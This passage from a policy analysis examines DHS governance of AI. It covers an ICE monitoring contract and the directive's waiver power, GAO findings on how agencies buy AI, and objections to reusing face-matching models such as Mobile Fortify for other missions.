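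An ICE contract could soon test the ban. In September 2026 ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services $125 million for services that would let the agency monitor a million people and identify potential crime or fraud before it happens. DHS had been working on the system with another contractor, CACI, since at least 2020, according to records that Democracy Forward obtained and shared with Wilkinson's outlet, FedScoop.

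ICE replied that its use of AI is subject to rules on governance, documentation and reporting. If the contractor uses AI for this work, ICE's information technology office will assess whether that use is consistent with the revised directive. ICE did not confirm in its reply that the contractor would use AI, or say whether it thought the ban covered monitoring on this scale.

Wilkinson reports no case in which the chief AI officer has used the waiver, so the critics are objecting to a power that may never be used. ICE might not need a waiver for this contract, because the directive prohibits only "improper" monitoring and ICE could argue that watching for fraud is proper. Still, the waiver weakens the case for central control, because it lets one central official suspend the policy. Requiring public notice and an expiration date for each waiver would meet two of Bowman's objections and still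 let DHS waive the policy in emergencies.

### Buying and sharing

DHS gets much of its AI from contractors, so what it can do with a system often depends on the contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases, four each at DHS and the Defense Department, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the purchases for variety, so the results can't show how common any problem is.

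Officials at all four agencies, and at the Commerce Department, told GAO that normal contracting was too slow for AI. For example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), a DHS component, bought generative AI to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster risk. A new contract would have missed key deadlines, so FEMA used an existing one. But the existing terms did not let FEMA require the vendor to keep testing the system after the award.

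After a vendor won the contract for a system that detects unusual activity on computer networks, CISA relied on experts to oversee the vendor. But it struggled to get access to data scientists and cybersecurity specialists, and officials reported delays as a result.

GAO criticized the agencies for failing to learn from such cases. OMB had told them to share what they knew about buying AI, but none of the four required its staff to collect lessons learned, and officials said they were not prepared to share them. GAO recommended that each agency require its staff to collect them. DHS agreed, as it had with the earlier audits.

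One of the FEMA cases also illustrates the argument for sharing. FEMA had bought software that identifies disaster damage from images but had not secured all the data rights it needed, so it could not share the results with other federal agencies or the states, although officials said sharing them would be key to disaster recovery. DHS would have the same problem following the subcommittee's advice to make more use of its data wherever a contractor controlled the rights.

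The revised Directive 139-08 instructs DHS to offer its custom code, AI models and related data to other parts of the department and the rest of the government, and to publish AI code as open-source software. This follows OMB policy and could keep agencies from paying twice for the same work. Bowman welcomed the open-source rule because it might increase transparency.

He objected to reusing a model for a different mission. DHS reviews a model's effects on privacy and civil rights with a particular purpose in mind, so the review may no longer apply if another component adopts the model for something else. A false match at an airport counter might delay a traveler for a few minutes while an officer checks a passport, but the same error during an immigration arrest could lead to someone being wrongly detained. This objection is similar to the one about data lakes, except that the model is put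 to a new use along with the data.

DHS components already share AI in this way. ICE officers use an app called Mobile Fortify, which sends images of faces, fingerprints and identity documents to matching systems run by CBP. According to EconoTimes, ICE stated in the inventory that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models behind the app. DHS classifies the app as high-impact and said that sufficient protocols were in place to monitor for harm to privacy and civil rights, but it published no monitoring results or error rate. CBP may have tested the models thoroughly for its own work, but that would not show how they perform on photographs ICE officers take in the street. A new review for each mission, with tests under the conditions in which officers will use the system, would answer much of Bowman's objection while letting components share what they build.
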